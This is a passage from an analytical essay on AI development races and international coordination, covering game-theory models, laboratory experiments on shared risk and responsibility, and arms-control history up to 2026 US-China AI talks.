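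At low risk, the companies can't keep pace with the threshold forever, because either would gain by racing ahead. At high risk, keeping pace is an equilibrium and racing no matter what is not, because a leader gains from a short slowdown even if its rival never slows. At intermediate risk, both are equilibria, as in one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples. By their formulas, if the companies start even, each gets 0.40 when both keep pace and about 0.34 when both race. But if a company has a small lead over a rival committed to racing, it gets 0.3396 by slowing down and 0.3448 by racing. Both would be better off slowing down together, but neither wants to slow down first. This is again a stag hunt, but here it follows from the profits and risks instead of being assumed.

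Faster safety research and greater patience make restraint easier to sustain, while secrecy makes it harder. If companies see each other's progress only when a model is released, one can race unseen and build a lead that its rival can't undo. In the middle range of risk, restraint then lasts only if the delay between building a model and releasing it is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators such as METR, working inside the companies, could remove the delay in seeing a rival's progress.

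This result differs from Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information is dangerous because the two models make different assumptions. Armstrong's teams choose their level of safety once, so they can respond to news of a close rival only by cutting more corners. Fudenberg and Koh's companies can respond to each other, so a company has less reason to cheat if it knows its rival would notice. The second assumption seems closer to the situation of real developers, who train one model after another and can change course, at least until one of them thinks it is about to win outright.

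### Waiting for someone else

A collective approach can also fail among actors who have no wish to beat each other. The earlier example of five careless checkers assumed that each relied on the others. *Volunteer's Dilemma*, by the sociologist Andreas Diekmann (1985), showed why they might. It introduced a game in which one volunteer is enough to benefit everybody, but the volunteer ends up worse off than the others. For instance, five government institutes might each be able to run an expensive test that would reveal a dangerous flaw in a model, and all five would benefit from the result.

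Suppose each actor gains b if anyone acts, and an actor who acts loses c, which is less than b. An actor should wait if somebody else will act, and act if nobody else will. If all n actors are alike and can't coordinate, then in equilibrium each waits with some probability q. Acting yields b − c for certain. Waiting yields b unless all n − 1 others also wait, for an average of b(1 − qⁿ⁻¹). Actors are willing to leave the choice to chance only if these payoffs are equal, so qⁿ⁻¹ = c/b. The chance that all n actors wait is therefore qⁿ, or (c/b)^(n/(n−1)).

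With c/b = 0.25, this gives:

| Actors | Chance that a given actor acts | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 6% |
| 5 | 29% | 18% |
| 10 | 14% | 21% |

If each of five actors still acted 75% of the time, all five would fail to act only once in a thousand cases. But as the group grows, each actor becomes so much less likely to act that the chance of nobody acting rises. Everyone's average payoff stays at b − c for any size of group, so the extra actors make nobody better off.

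More hopefully, the chance that nobody acts never exceeds c/b, so it is small if the burden of acting is small compared with the benefit. *Cooperation as a volunteer's dilemma and the strategy of conflict* draws the counterintuitive lesson that making inaction more damaging makes action more likely. If the benefit to each of five institutes were four times as large, the chance that none would run the test would fall from 18% to 3%. But b includes only the actor's own benefit, and a disaster that an institute could have prevented may have very little effect on its budget and reputation.

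The problem also largely disappears if everyone knows whose job it is. If one institute is responsible for the test, the others can safely wait, and the responsible institute will run it without the threat of a penalty because it prefers b − c to nothing. This supports Thompson's remedy of naming overseers in advance, provided that b exceeds c for whoever gets the job. *Let George Do It* points out that large groups often do produce shared benefits, and laboratory experiments have tested whether larger groups fail more often.

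### Known and unknown danger points

Most work on danger points concerns climate treaties. In a simple example, ten countries each decide how much pollution to cut. Each unit cut costs the country making it 4 and gives all ten countries a benefit of 1 each. The group gains 10 from a cut that costs 4, but the country making it loses 3, so no country wants to cut. This is a ten-player prisoner's dilemma.

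Now suppose that a catastrophe will cost each country 20 unless they cut at least 50 units in total, and that everyone knows this threshold. If the other nine countries cut 5 each, the tenth loses 15 by also cutting 5 (a cost of 20 minus its own benefit of 5), but loses 20 in the catastrophe if it cuts nothing. Cutting 4 would save it only 3 and still cause the catastrophe. A treaty to cut 5 each therefore doesn't need to punish anyone, because every country knows that its own share is decisive. The countries still need the treaty to settle on this outcome, because every country cutting nothing is also an equilibrium, as none would cut 50 units alone.

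Suppose instead that the danger point could be any whole number from 31 to 70, all equally likely. The average is still about 50, but one more unit of cuts now lowers the chance of catastrophe by at most 1/40. That reduction is worth at most 0.5 to the country making the cut. With the ordinary benefit of 1, the country gains at most 1.5 from a unit that costs it 4. Whatever the total level of cuts, every country does better by cutting less, so cooperation collapses completely.

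The change is sudden. In this example, cooperation can survive with six equally likely danger points close to 50 but not with seven, because the last unit's share of the catastrophe, 20/7, is then less than its net cost of 3. Barrett and Dannenberg describe such a dividing line, with collective action succeeding on one side and failing on the other, and they tested it in the laboratory.

Uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be does much less to undermine cooperation. If the loss is equally likely to be 10 or 30, it still averages 20, so countries that go by averages will behave as before. Barrett (2013), in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, reached the same conclusion for treaties generally. He also found that knowing the danger point isn't enough to sustain cooperation if avoiding the catastrophe is worth little more than it costs. In the example, avoiding a loss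 of 10 per country would not justify a net cost of 15.

The threshold for AI seems too uncertain for developers to coordinate on. Researchers disagree about which capabilities would make a loss of control likely, and nobody knows how much more training would lead to it. Safety frameworks do set capability thresholds, but these are the developers' own judgments. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, companies always know exactly where the safety threshold is. If real companies place it differently, a company that thinks it is keeping pace may appear to its rival to be cheating. A government could create a clear threshold by attaching a large penalty to exceeding a measurable limit, such as a cap on the computing power used in training. That would give developers something definite to coordinate on, but it would bring back the need for enforcement.

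### What the race models leave out

Most race models fix the payoffs in advance, although much of AI governance is meant to change them. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) criticises existing models for concentrating on winner-takes-all arms races, and notes that users' expectations and regulators' scrutiny also affect how companies design their AI models and what they disclose. If several companies can share the market, a company that comes second loses much less and has less reason to cut corners. Fudenberg and Koh's model partly answers this criticism, because both companies keep earning as they advance and their incentive to race depends on how far ahead of safety they are.

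Reputation could change the two-developer game in the same way. Suppose customers who learn that a developer has dropped its safety tests take away business worth 1.5. They can do this only if the rival still runs the tests, since otherwise there is no safer company to go to. The payoff from being the only developer to drop the tests then falls from 4 to 2.5, which turns the prisoner's dilemma into the stag hunt. This effect depends on whether outsiders can see what a developer does, because customers can't punish a shortened test that they never hear about.

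The models also treat a developer as a single person with one goal, but a company contains people who want different things. Several prominent safety researchers resigned from OpenAI and other laboratories in 2024, complaining that release dates were taking precedence over safety. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development. Staff who can leave or speak out may restrain a developer in ways that its profits don't predict. But a manager whose bonus depends on the next launch may take risks that are bad for the company as a whole.

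Finally, these models assume that safety always slows a developer down. A commenter in the LessWrong forum discussion *AI arms race* objected that systems need some safety to work in the real world at all. A coding assistant that deletes its users' files won't sell, however early it comes out, so developers have good reason to fix that kind of problem without any rule. The race models apply better to precautions that take time and that customers would never notice, such as testing for a rare catastrophic failure.

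## Laboratory experiments: shared responsibility and uncertain thresholds

The models of waiting and danger thresholds assume that people work out what benefits them most and do it. Experimenters have tested this by giving people small versions of the same choices, usually for real money. Most of the players were students, so the results are better evidence that a mechanism exists than of how strongly it affects a government or a company.

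### Bystanders who could each have helped

In the volunteer's dilemma, one person's action is enough for everybody. Darley and Latané (1968) created an emergency with this structure in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*. They put students in New York in separate rooms to discuss college life over an intercom. One of the voices, which was a recording, mentioned being prone to seizures and later seemed to have one. Of the students who thought they were the only listener, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 62% of those who thought there was one other listener and 31% of those who thought there were four others. Many of those who did nothing were visibly upset, so indifference is a poor explanation for their inaction.

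The victim's chance of getting help would have changed much less than each listener's chance of helping. If two listeners each help 62% of the time, independently, at least one helps in 86% of cases. With five listeners at 31% each, the figure is 84%, almost the same as for one listener alone. The experiment was also small, with only 13 or 26 students for each group size.

*The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer and colleagues, 2011), a meta-analysis of 105 results covering more than 7,700 people, found that individuals were less likely on average to help when others were present, but that the effect was weaker in dangerous emergencies. *Would I Be Helped?* (Philpot and colleagues, 2020) examined security-camera footage of 219 street conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster. At least one bystander intervened in about nine out of ten conflicts, and somebody was more likely to intervene when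 more people were present.

A government institute that finds an ambiguous warning sign in an AI model may not know how serious it is or whether another institute is already investigating. It is more like the students listening over the intercom than people watching a street fight, who can see that the fight is serious and whether anyone else has stepped in. Institutes would remove part of the problem by telling each other what they are working on.

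### Harm that takes only one person

The release of a dangerous model can have the opposite structure, because one developer that doesn't hold back is enough to cause the harm. *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (Falk, Neuber and Szech, 2020) tested this structure with mice. In Bonn, 124 people each decided alone whether to take €10 and have a healthy mouse gassed, or to give up the money and save the mouse. Another 128 people made the choice in groups of eight, with eight mice per group. Anyone who agreed to the killing received €10, but one person's agreement was enough for all eight mice to be killed.

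Of those deciding alone, 46.0% took the money, compared with 58.6% in groups. Every mouse in all 16 groups died. (These were surplus laboratory animals that would otherwise have been gassed anyway, so the experiment saved some of them. The participants learned this only afterwards.)

Most of that outcome follows from the rule that one member's agreement was enough to kill the group's mice. Even if people had decided in groups exactly as they did alone, all eight members would have refused the money only 0.7% of the time. For half the groups to save their mice, each member would have had to refuse about 92% of the time. Reducing the diffusion of responsibility would therefore have saved very few mice unless it made people far more likely to refuse than they were alone.

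The effect on individuals may still be larger than the 12.6-point difference, because people in groups were agreeing to eight deaths rather than one. Falk and colleagues estimate that only 8.9% would have agreed to kill eight mice if deciding alone, but they derived this figure from a statistical model and did not test it.

Beliefs about other people mattered a great deal. The more likely participants thought it was that at least one other person would take the money, the more often they took it themselves. They might have adopted that belief as an excuse, so Falk and colleagues asked 87 uninvolved people to predict how players would behave in a second version of the experiment, and paid them for accuracy. These predictions were about as optimistic as the players' own, which makes self-serving beliefs a less likely explanation.

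That second version replaced the mice with donations to a charity for children with cancer. The share of people who chose selfishly was 39.7% among those deciding alone and 58.3% in groups. When everyone unexpectedly had to choose again, it rose by 12.5 points in groups and by less than one point among those deciding alone. In a further version, group members chose one after another and could see what earlier members had done. Once somebody had destroyed the group's donation, about 95% of those who followed took the money as well. This was individually reasonable, since refusing would no longer have helped the charity.

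Falk and colleagues call this reasoning "replacement logic" and give examples from business and politics. Andrew Fastow, the finance chief who helped hide Enron's losses, said that if he had refused, "they would have just found another CFO", though he added that this did not excuse him. An AI developer reasons the same way if it releases a risky model because a rival would otherwise release one. The argument can be correct for each developer and still lead all of them to a result that most would have preferred to avoid.

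The same team ran both the mouse and the charity experiments, so the second is not an independent replication. Other researchers have studied the related question of whom people blame for a group decision. In earlier experiments, three players chose in turn between an equal and an unequal division of money, and other players could pay to punish them. The player whose choice settled the outcome usually received the most punishment. Kraus (2026), in *Responsibility Attribution Under Institutional Variation*, ran a modified version with 270 participants and did not reproduce this result. Players mainly punished whoever first chose the unequal division. Kraus had added a preselected option and, in some sessions, assigned roles by school grades, so the result limits the earlier finding but does not refute it. If the public blames AI developers in the same way, the first to drop a safety rule would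 receive most of the blame, and those that followed would risk less.

### Reaching a known target

Milinski and colleagues (2008) introduced the standard experiment on shared danger in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*. Students played in thirty groups of six. Each student received €40 and could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a climate fund in each of ten rounds. If the group collected €120, everyone kept their remaining money. If it fell short, they all lost their savings with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%, depending on the version. Five of the ten groups reached the target at 90% risk, one of ten at 50%, and none at 10%.

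Whether failure was a mistake depended on the risk. A player who pays a fair share of €20 is sure to keep €20 if the group succeeds. If nobody pays anything, each player keeps an average of €4 at 90% risk, €20 at 50% and €36 at 10%. At 10% risk, then, the groups were financially right not to pay. Failure was clearly a mistake for the group only at 90% risk, and half the groups failed at that level even though they knew the exact target.

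A later experiment did not reproduce that failure rate. Vicens, Bueno-Guerra and colleagues (2018), in *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, repeated the 90% version at a public fair in Barcelona, with players aged from 11 to 73. All 24 groups with equal starting money reached the target. The Barcelona players paid more than their fair share early and paid less once they were safe, whereas the German students had fallen behind and tried to catch up in the last rounds. It is hard to say why the Barcelona groups did so much better, because the populations differed and so did the use of the money, which went to planting trees in Barcelona and to a newspaper advertisement in the original.

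### Hiding the location of the threshold

In Milinski's game, the players knew how much they had to collect. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, varied whether players knew this in an experiment with 400 students at the University of Magdeburg, in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and ten at €1 each for a common pool. Each member of the group received €0.05 for every chip in the pool. If the pool fell short of a threshold, each member lost €15. Before buying, the students proposed a group target and pledged individual contributions, but neither was binding.

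With the threshold fixed at 150 chips, eight of ten groups avoided the loss. When the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, all ten did. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, none did, and average contributions fell from 151 chips to 77. All ten groups that faced both kinds of uncertainty also failed.

The reason, as in the earlier example of ten countries cutting pollution, is that each player's share is decisive only if the threshold is known. If the threshold is 150 chips and the other nine players have bought 135, the tenth can buy the last 15 for €6, get €0.75 back and avoid losing €15. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, an expensive chip bought after the hundredth costs €1 and is worth €2 to the group, but only €0.20 to its buyer. The group would therefore do best to buy all 200 chips, but self-interested players would end up buying none.

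Players were more generous than this calculation predicts. Only about a third bought nothing, and slightly more than a third bought exactly the ten cheap chips. But if all ten players bought those ten chips each, the pool would reach only 100, the point where the risk starts to fall.

Pledges were a poor guide to contributions when the threshold was uncertain. Players facing an uncertain threshold proposed higher targets and pledged slightly more than players who knew the threshold. But 82% of them contributed less than they had pledged, compared with 2% of those who knew the threshold. In a questionnaire, players said they had used proposals to encourage others to contribute.

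In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg tested three narrower ranges with 300 new students and compared them with two of the earlier treatments. At these prices, the dividing line between success and failure should be a range about 15.8 chips wide (the €15 loss divided by the €0.95 net cost of an expensive chip).

| Possible thresholds | Average group contribution | Players who gave at least what they pledged | Outcome for ten groups |
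|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 150.9 | 98% | Eight avoided the loss |
| 145–155 | 153.5 | 80% | Four removed the risk; six had a 30–80% chance of escape |
| 140–160 | 117.4 | 55% | None had any chance of escape |
| 135–165 | 112.9 | 46% | None had any chance of escape |
| 100–200 | 77.2 | 18% | One had a 7% chance of escape, but lost |

The change between the second and third rows closely matches the prediction. Contributions fell by only about a quarter, but this put them below the threshold, so the remaining contributions did nothing to prevent the disaster.

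### Replications over ten rounds

Several later experiments also found that uncertainty about the threshold reduces contributions. Some of these had ten rounds, and in some the players did not know how likely each possible threshold was. *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, by Hurlstone, White and Newell, reports a larger experiment with mixed results. Its 750 participants played in groups of five, and each group had a total of 200 tokens to contribute over ten rounds. Uncertainty made no significant difference to total contributions when the average threshold was 100 tokens, but it reduced them when the average was 150.

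However, groups that contribute the same amount may not be equally safe. A group that collects 100 tokens is safe if the threshold is known to be 100, but has only an even chance of being safe if the threshold could be anywhere from 50 to 150. The result does show that people can keep contributing when stopping would be in their self-interest, at least if the target is not too demanding.

Hurlstone and colleagues also tested warnings. Halfway through, some groups learned that the threshold was closer to 150 than to 100 and lay within a narrower range. They contributed more than groups that received no warning, but not significantly more in total than groups that had known from the start that the threshold lay between 100 and 200. After the warning, they had only five rounds left and could add at most 100 tokens. In the researchers' earlier experiment, where the expected threshold stayed the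 same, a warning that removed 70% of the uncertainty had no effect, while one that removed 90% raised contributions to about the level of groups that knew the threshold. AI evaluations that give developers a somewhat better idea of where the danger lies might therefore change very little.

### An AI race between people

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han paired people online as rival companies in an AI race and analysed the choices of 338 of them. In each round a player chose Safe, which moved the company one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved it one and a half steps and brought a larger immediate payoff. After the fifth round, the race had a 20% chance of ending each round, and the leader at the end won a large prize. The winner could still lose everything, and the probability of this rose with its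 share of unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

The researchers had registered two predictions in advance, and both failed. Players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk, measured beforehand, did not predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns and found most clearly that players responded to their rivals. When a player had just chosen Safe and the two companies were level, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe.

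The evidence for the claim in the title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were about a quarter lower for each step of lead, but this result was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a safe rival, the estimate is reversed, with those further ahead slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that these patterns are exploratory and do not establish causes. Since every player had a rival, the experiment cannot show how much of the unsafe behaviour came from competition. The risk fell only on the player who took it, whereas a real AI disaster could harm the rival and everyone else.

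What the experiment adds is some evidence that people treat safety as conditional on what a rival does, as in the stag hunt.

### From students to states and companies

The size of the loss relative to the cost of preventing it matters more than the small stakes in Barrett and Dannenberg's game. Multiplying every amount by a billion would not move the predicted dividing line, but if each player had stood to lose €95 instead of €15, contributing could have been worthwhile even with a threshold anywhere from 100 to 200. An AI catastrophe could be far worse than the cost of avoiding it, so uncertainty about the danger point need not rule out cooperation. But governments and companies would have to believe in the danger and count most of the loss as their own. They also have no agreed range of possible thresholds, whereas the students knew the range and watched a wheel spin to set the threshold.

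In these experiments, students usually play with strangers for an hour, while states and large companies deal with each other for years. Repeated interaction does not reliably sustain cooperation. Falk's participants became more selfish after learning that someone in their group had destroyed the donation, while players in Hurlstone's ten-round games kept contributing. If AI developers have visibly shown restraint in the past, they probably have some reason to continue, but they can use past broken promises as an excuse to stop. They may also have no chance to learn from a catastrophe after it happens.

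Negotiators can also talk for much longer than the students could. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, which tested groups of three, seven and eleven, suggests that even a minimal exchange helps in Milinski's game. But the students with an uncertain threshold could communicate too, and most of them broke the pledges they made. More talk is unlikely to be enough where each party still gains by contributing less.

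Ministers and executives, unlike most of these players, decide on behalf of other people. *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* reports a version of Milinski's game with 630 students, in which some groups elected representatives to play for them. Voters tended to pick selfish players, who contributed less than their share and relied on fairer players to make up the difference. This often worked, but it would be dangerous for several AI powers to try it at once, since somebody has to make up the difference. In Barcelona, where players had unequal wealth, the poorest gave 71% of their money and the richest 47%. Every group there succeeded, but some other experiments Vicens and colleagues review found that inequality made success less likely.

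None of these threshold games let players fine or exclude those who contributed too little. States can do both, and Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that states need such measures when fear of crossing the threshold is too weak a deterrent. They point to the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. But states would first have to find out who was breaking the rules. In the laboratory a computer reported every contribution accurately, whereas an AI developer's rivals often have little information beyond what the developer tells them.

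## Historical cases: arms control and technology cooperation during crises

Nuclear-armed states have long used satellites, inspectors and regular meetings to check on rivals they distrust. Inspections and meetings need at least tolerable relations. When two powers fall out over an invasion or an arms sale, the arrangements that limit their weapons often suffer too, although the weapons are as dangerous as before. Cooperation on AI could suffer in the same way, since much of it depends on the United States and China.

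### How a crisis stops cooperation

Cancelling talks is an easy way to protest. A government that wants to punish a rival can impose sanctions, which hurt its own companies, or move troops, which could start a war. Skipping a meeting does it almost no immediate harm, everybody notices, and it can come back later. Talks that haven't yet produced anything are the easiest to give up, so new cooperation is especially vulnerable.

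A crisis also makes treaties harder to ratify. The US Senate has to approve a treaty by a two-thirds majority, and senators who might have tolerated a deal with a rival don't want to vote for one while the rival is invading another country.

Inspectors need visas, flights and access to military bases, and states in conflict restrict all three. Once inspections stop, each side loses its evidence that the other is complying, and suspicion can grow even if nobody has cheated. In Dasdan's repeated game, with the same payoffs as before, a rule holds if ψδ/(1 − δ) is at least 1, where ψ is the chance of detection and δ is the weight on next year's benefits. A crisis can lower both. If detection is certain and δ is 0.6, the figure is 1.5 and the rule holds. If a crisis halves the chance of detection, the figure drops to 0.75. If detection stays certain but δ falls to 0.45 because both sides expect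 the agreement to end soon, it drops to 0.82. In both cases the agreement fails even though the gain from cheating has not increased.

Governments sometimes also make cooperation on one issue conditional on concessions on another. President Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger offered the Soviet Union arms control and trade in the hope that it would show restraint elsewhere. Linking issues this way can make more deals possible, but a dispute over one issue can then endanger an agreement on another.

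### The Baruch Plan and SALT II

On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or control all dangerous nuclear activity, from uranium mines onward. It would send inspectors everywhere, and no state could veto the punishment of violators. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead that states ban and destroy their bombs first and set up controls afterwards. The commission approved Baruch's plan on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan then stalled in the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

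No cooperation had begun under the plan, though it is often listed as an example of cooperation that the Cold War destroyed. Worsening relations made agreement less likely, but the dispute about the order of steps would have been hard to settle even in a calmer year, because whichever side disarmed or opened its territory first would have had only a promise in return.

SALT II is a better example of a crisis damaging arms control. On 18 June 1979, Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed the treaty, which limited each side to 2,400 long-range missile launchers and bombers at first and 2,250 later. Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in the last week of December. On 3 January 1980, Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote, and the Senate never voted on the treaty.

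However, the treaty was already in trouble. In September 1979, an uproar over a Soviet brigade that had been in Cuba for years delayed the Senate's work on it. On 20 December, a few days before the invasion, the Senate Armed Services Committee adopted a report against the treaty by ten votes to none, with seven abstentions. Carter might well have lost the Senate vote even without the invasion.

The invasion ended the effort to ratify SALT II, but both governments said they would respect its limits as long as the other did. For more than six years they largely did so, though each accused the other of violations. Ronald Reagan, who had campaigned against the treaty, had a missile submarine dismantled in 1985 to stay under one of its ceilings. He renounced the limits in May 1986, and the United States exceeded them that November. The limits lasted partly because SALT II relied on satellites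 to count launchers, so neither side needed the other's permission to check.

### Three treaties that ended without a sudden crisis

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 restricted defences against missiles, on the theory that a well-defended country might be more willing to attack. George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal on 13 December 2001, and the treaty ended six months later. Relations with Russia were unusually warm at the time, but Bush wanted defences that the treaty prohibited, to protect against countries such as North Korea and Iran. Vladimir Putin called the decision a mistake but signed a new treaty on nuclear reductions with Bush in May 2002. Russia abandoned START II, an earlier treaty that had never taken effect, the day after the ABM Treaty ended.

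The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty was negotiated despite a crisis but later collapsed amid mistrust. Soviet negotiators walked out in November 1983, when American missiles began arriving in West Germany. Talks resumed in March 1985, and Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the treaty in December 1987. The two sides destroyed 2,692 missiles under it. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied. Inspections had ended on schedule in 2001, so there were no inspectors to help settle the dispute. Russia displayed the missile's launch canister in January 2019, but this could not prove the missile's range. The United States withdrew that August, partly because China, which had never joined the treaty, had built many missiles of the banned kind.

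Under the Open Skies Treaty, in force from 2002, members flew unarmed surveillance planes over each other's territory. A dispute between Russia and Georgia over flights near two breakaway regions prevented the members from agreeing on a schedule for 2018, and no regular flights took place that year. The United States cited that dispute and Russian limits on flights over Kaliningrad when it left in November 2020. Russia left in December 2021 after failing to get assurances that the remaining members would not pass their images to the United States. Most of the other members stayed.

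The endings of the ABM, INF and Open Skies treaties all count as erosion, but a sudden crisis explains none of them very well. One party wanted weapons that the ABM Treaty prohibited. The INF Treaty's inspections had ended while the treaty was still in force. A territorial dispute affected Open Skies because parties linked the two.

### New START, from suspension to expiry

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each from 2018. Satellites can count missiles but not the warheads inside them, so the treaty allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. Its breakdown went through most of the steps described above:

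- In March 2020 both sides paused inspections because of COVID-19.
- In August 2022, six months after invading Ukraine, Russia refused to restart them, arguing that sanctions kept its own inspectors from travelling.
- In November 2022 it postponed a meeting of the treaty's commission.
- On 21 February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation. He complained that the West was helping Ukraine to strike Russian bomber bases while asking to inspect them.
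- The United States then stopped sharing most of its own data.

Three months before the suspension, Lewis and Stein (2022) asked in *New New START or New Finish?* how anyone could carry out on-site inspections during a conventional war, and nobody found an answer. Yet Russia said it would respect the numerical limits, and it kept giving notice of missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement. The US State Department later judged that Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024, which inspections could have helped to check.

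New START expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to keep to its limits for another year if the United States did the same. Donald Trump preferred "a new, improved and modernized" deal that included China, according to the Brandon Sun's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). China had little reason to accept, since it had just over 600 warheads while the United States and Russia each had more than 5,000.

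*(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) described a reported handshake deal between the United States and Russia to do nothing drastic for six months while they discussed a successor to the treaty. When those six months ended in August, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that Washington had refused to hold a dialogue under current conditions. Gennady Gatilov, Russia's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, blamed the United States. *Гатилов* (Mamrov, 2026), a Russian state media report, quotes his claim that Washington was ready to put stored warheads back on its missiles, though he conceded that it was not yet talking about an outright build-up. In September the Kremlin's spokesman said talks should have begun "yesterday", according to *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (DeCamp, 2026).

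On 19 November the American, Russian and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that they set out no steps toward limiting arsenals. They also repeated Reagan and Gorbachev's statement that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". The five recognised nuclear powers had affirmed it in January 2022, weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine, so the statement is a poor guide to how states will behave. Putin said that nobody would be forced to comply with the summit's decisions, as The Korea Times reported in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

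### Channels that China closed and reopened

Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan on 2–3 August 2022. On 5 August China cancelled three sets of military talks and suspended cooperation in five other areas, including climate change and illegal drugs. The talks and cooperation were unrelated to the visit, but the United States wanted them, so China could use them to retaliate.

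Climate talks resumed that November, after Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Bali. Military contacts took longer to resume. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The presidents agreed to restore military talks in November 2023, and officials met again in January 2024.

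Nuclear talks went through the same cycle faster. American and Chinese officials met in Washington in November 2023 for the first such discussion in years. In July 2024, China announced that it would hold no further round, blaming American arms sales to Taiwan. In 2026, according to the Arms Control Association, officials from the two countries met quietly at multilateral gatherings to discuss American allegations that China had resumed nuclear testing. These meetings fell far short of regular talks.

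These episodes suggest that the United States and China can lose a channel within days and take between three months and several years to restore it. A channel meant for emergencies is of little use if one government closes it when an emergency begins.

### US–China talks on AI

The United States and China held their first official meeting on AI risk in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The American side raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese side complained about American restrictions on technology. On the same day, Biden raised tariffs on Chinese electric cars and computer chips. The two governments issued no joint statement and did not hold a second round before Biden left office.

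A narrower agreement followed in Lima on 16 November 2024, when Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. China had broken off nuclear talks four months earlier, so Xi was willing to say at a summit what his officials were not allowed to discuss. The statement included no way to verify compliance, and it ruled out something neither country had said it wanted to do.

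In 2025 the United States and China fought a tariff war and agreed a truce, but did not revive their Geneva dialogue on AI. Trump and Xi discussed AI guardrails at their Beijing summit in May 2026 but signed nothing, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). In September officials discussed AI during trade negotiations. *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) called this the first AI dialogue held under the trade talks. Later that month, during Xi's visit to Washington, the presidents agreed to set up a regular dialogue, with the next exchange in November, and to create a channel for reporting AI incidents.

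The two official texts, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, except that the White House version uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, where the Chinese one uses "AI". Both leave more important questions open. In Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, an account linked to China's state broadcaster listed what the two sides still had to agree on in the November round: what counts as a major risk, which incidents to report, how quickly to report them, and what happens if one side fails to do so. On 17 November, EconoTimes observed in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) that no public statement specified who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

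Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the dialogue to cover how to test advanced models before release. But Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The same argument comes up in domestic disputes over AI rules.

After the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said in a television interview that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). If both governments put this in writing, it would be much broader than the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. Multilateral talks on autonomous weapons run separately and decide by consensus. On 24 November, a caption in Caixin's commentary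 *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next round of the AI dialogue as set for that month.

The US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips on 16 November, three days before the summit. Xi met Trump anyway, which is encouraging because China might have responded to such a provocation in 2022 or 2024 by cancelling something.

The dialogue is fragile for other reasons too. It started within trade negotiations, and in September the presidents extended the trade truce by only two months, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). If the truce collapses, the AI talks could easily end too. Bessent also described relations between the two countries as now defined by the relationship between their presidents, in remarks quoted in Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From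 China* (2026). Four planned meetings in one year are a lot of contact, but little of it may continue under the next president.

### Crises that produced or spared cooperation

Negotiations on a nuclear test ban began in 1958, and crises both hindered and helped them. In May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and a summit in Paris, which might have advanced the ban, collapsed. In September 1961, during the Berlin crisis, the Soviet Union resumed testing, ending an informal pause.

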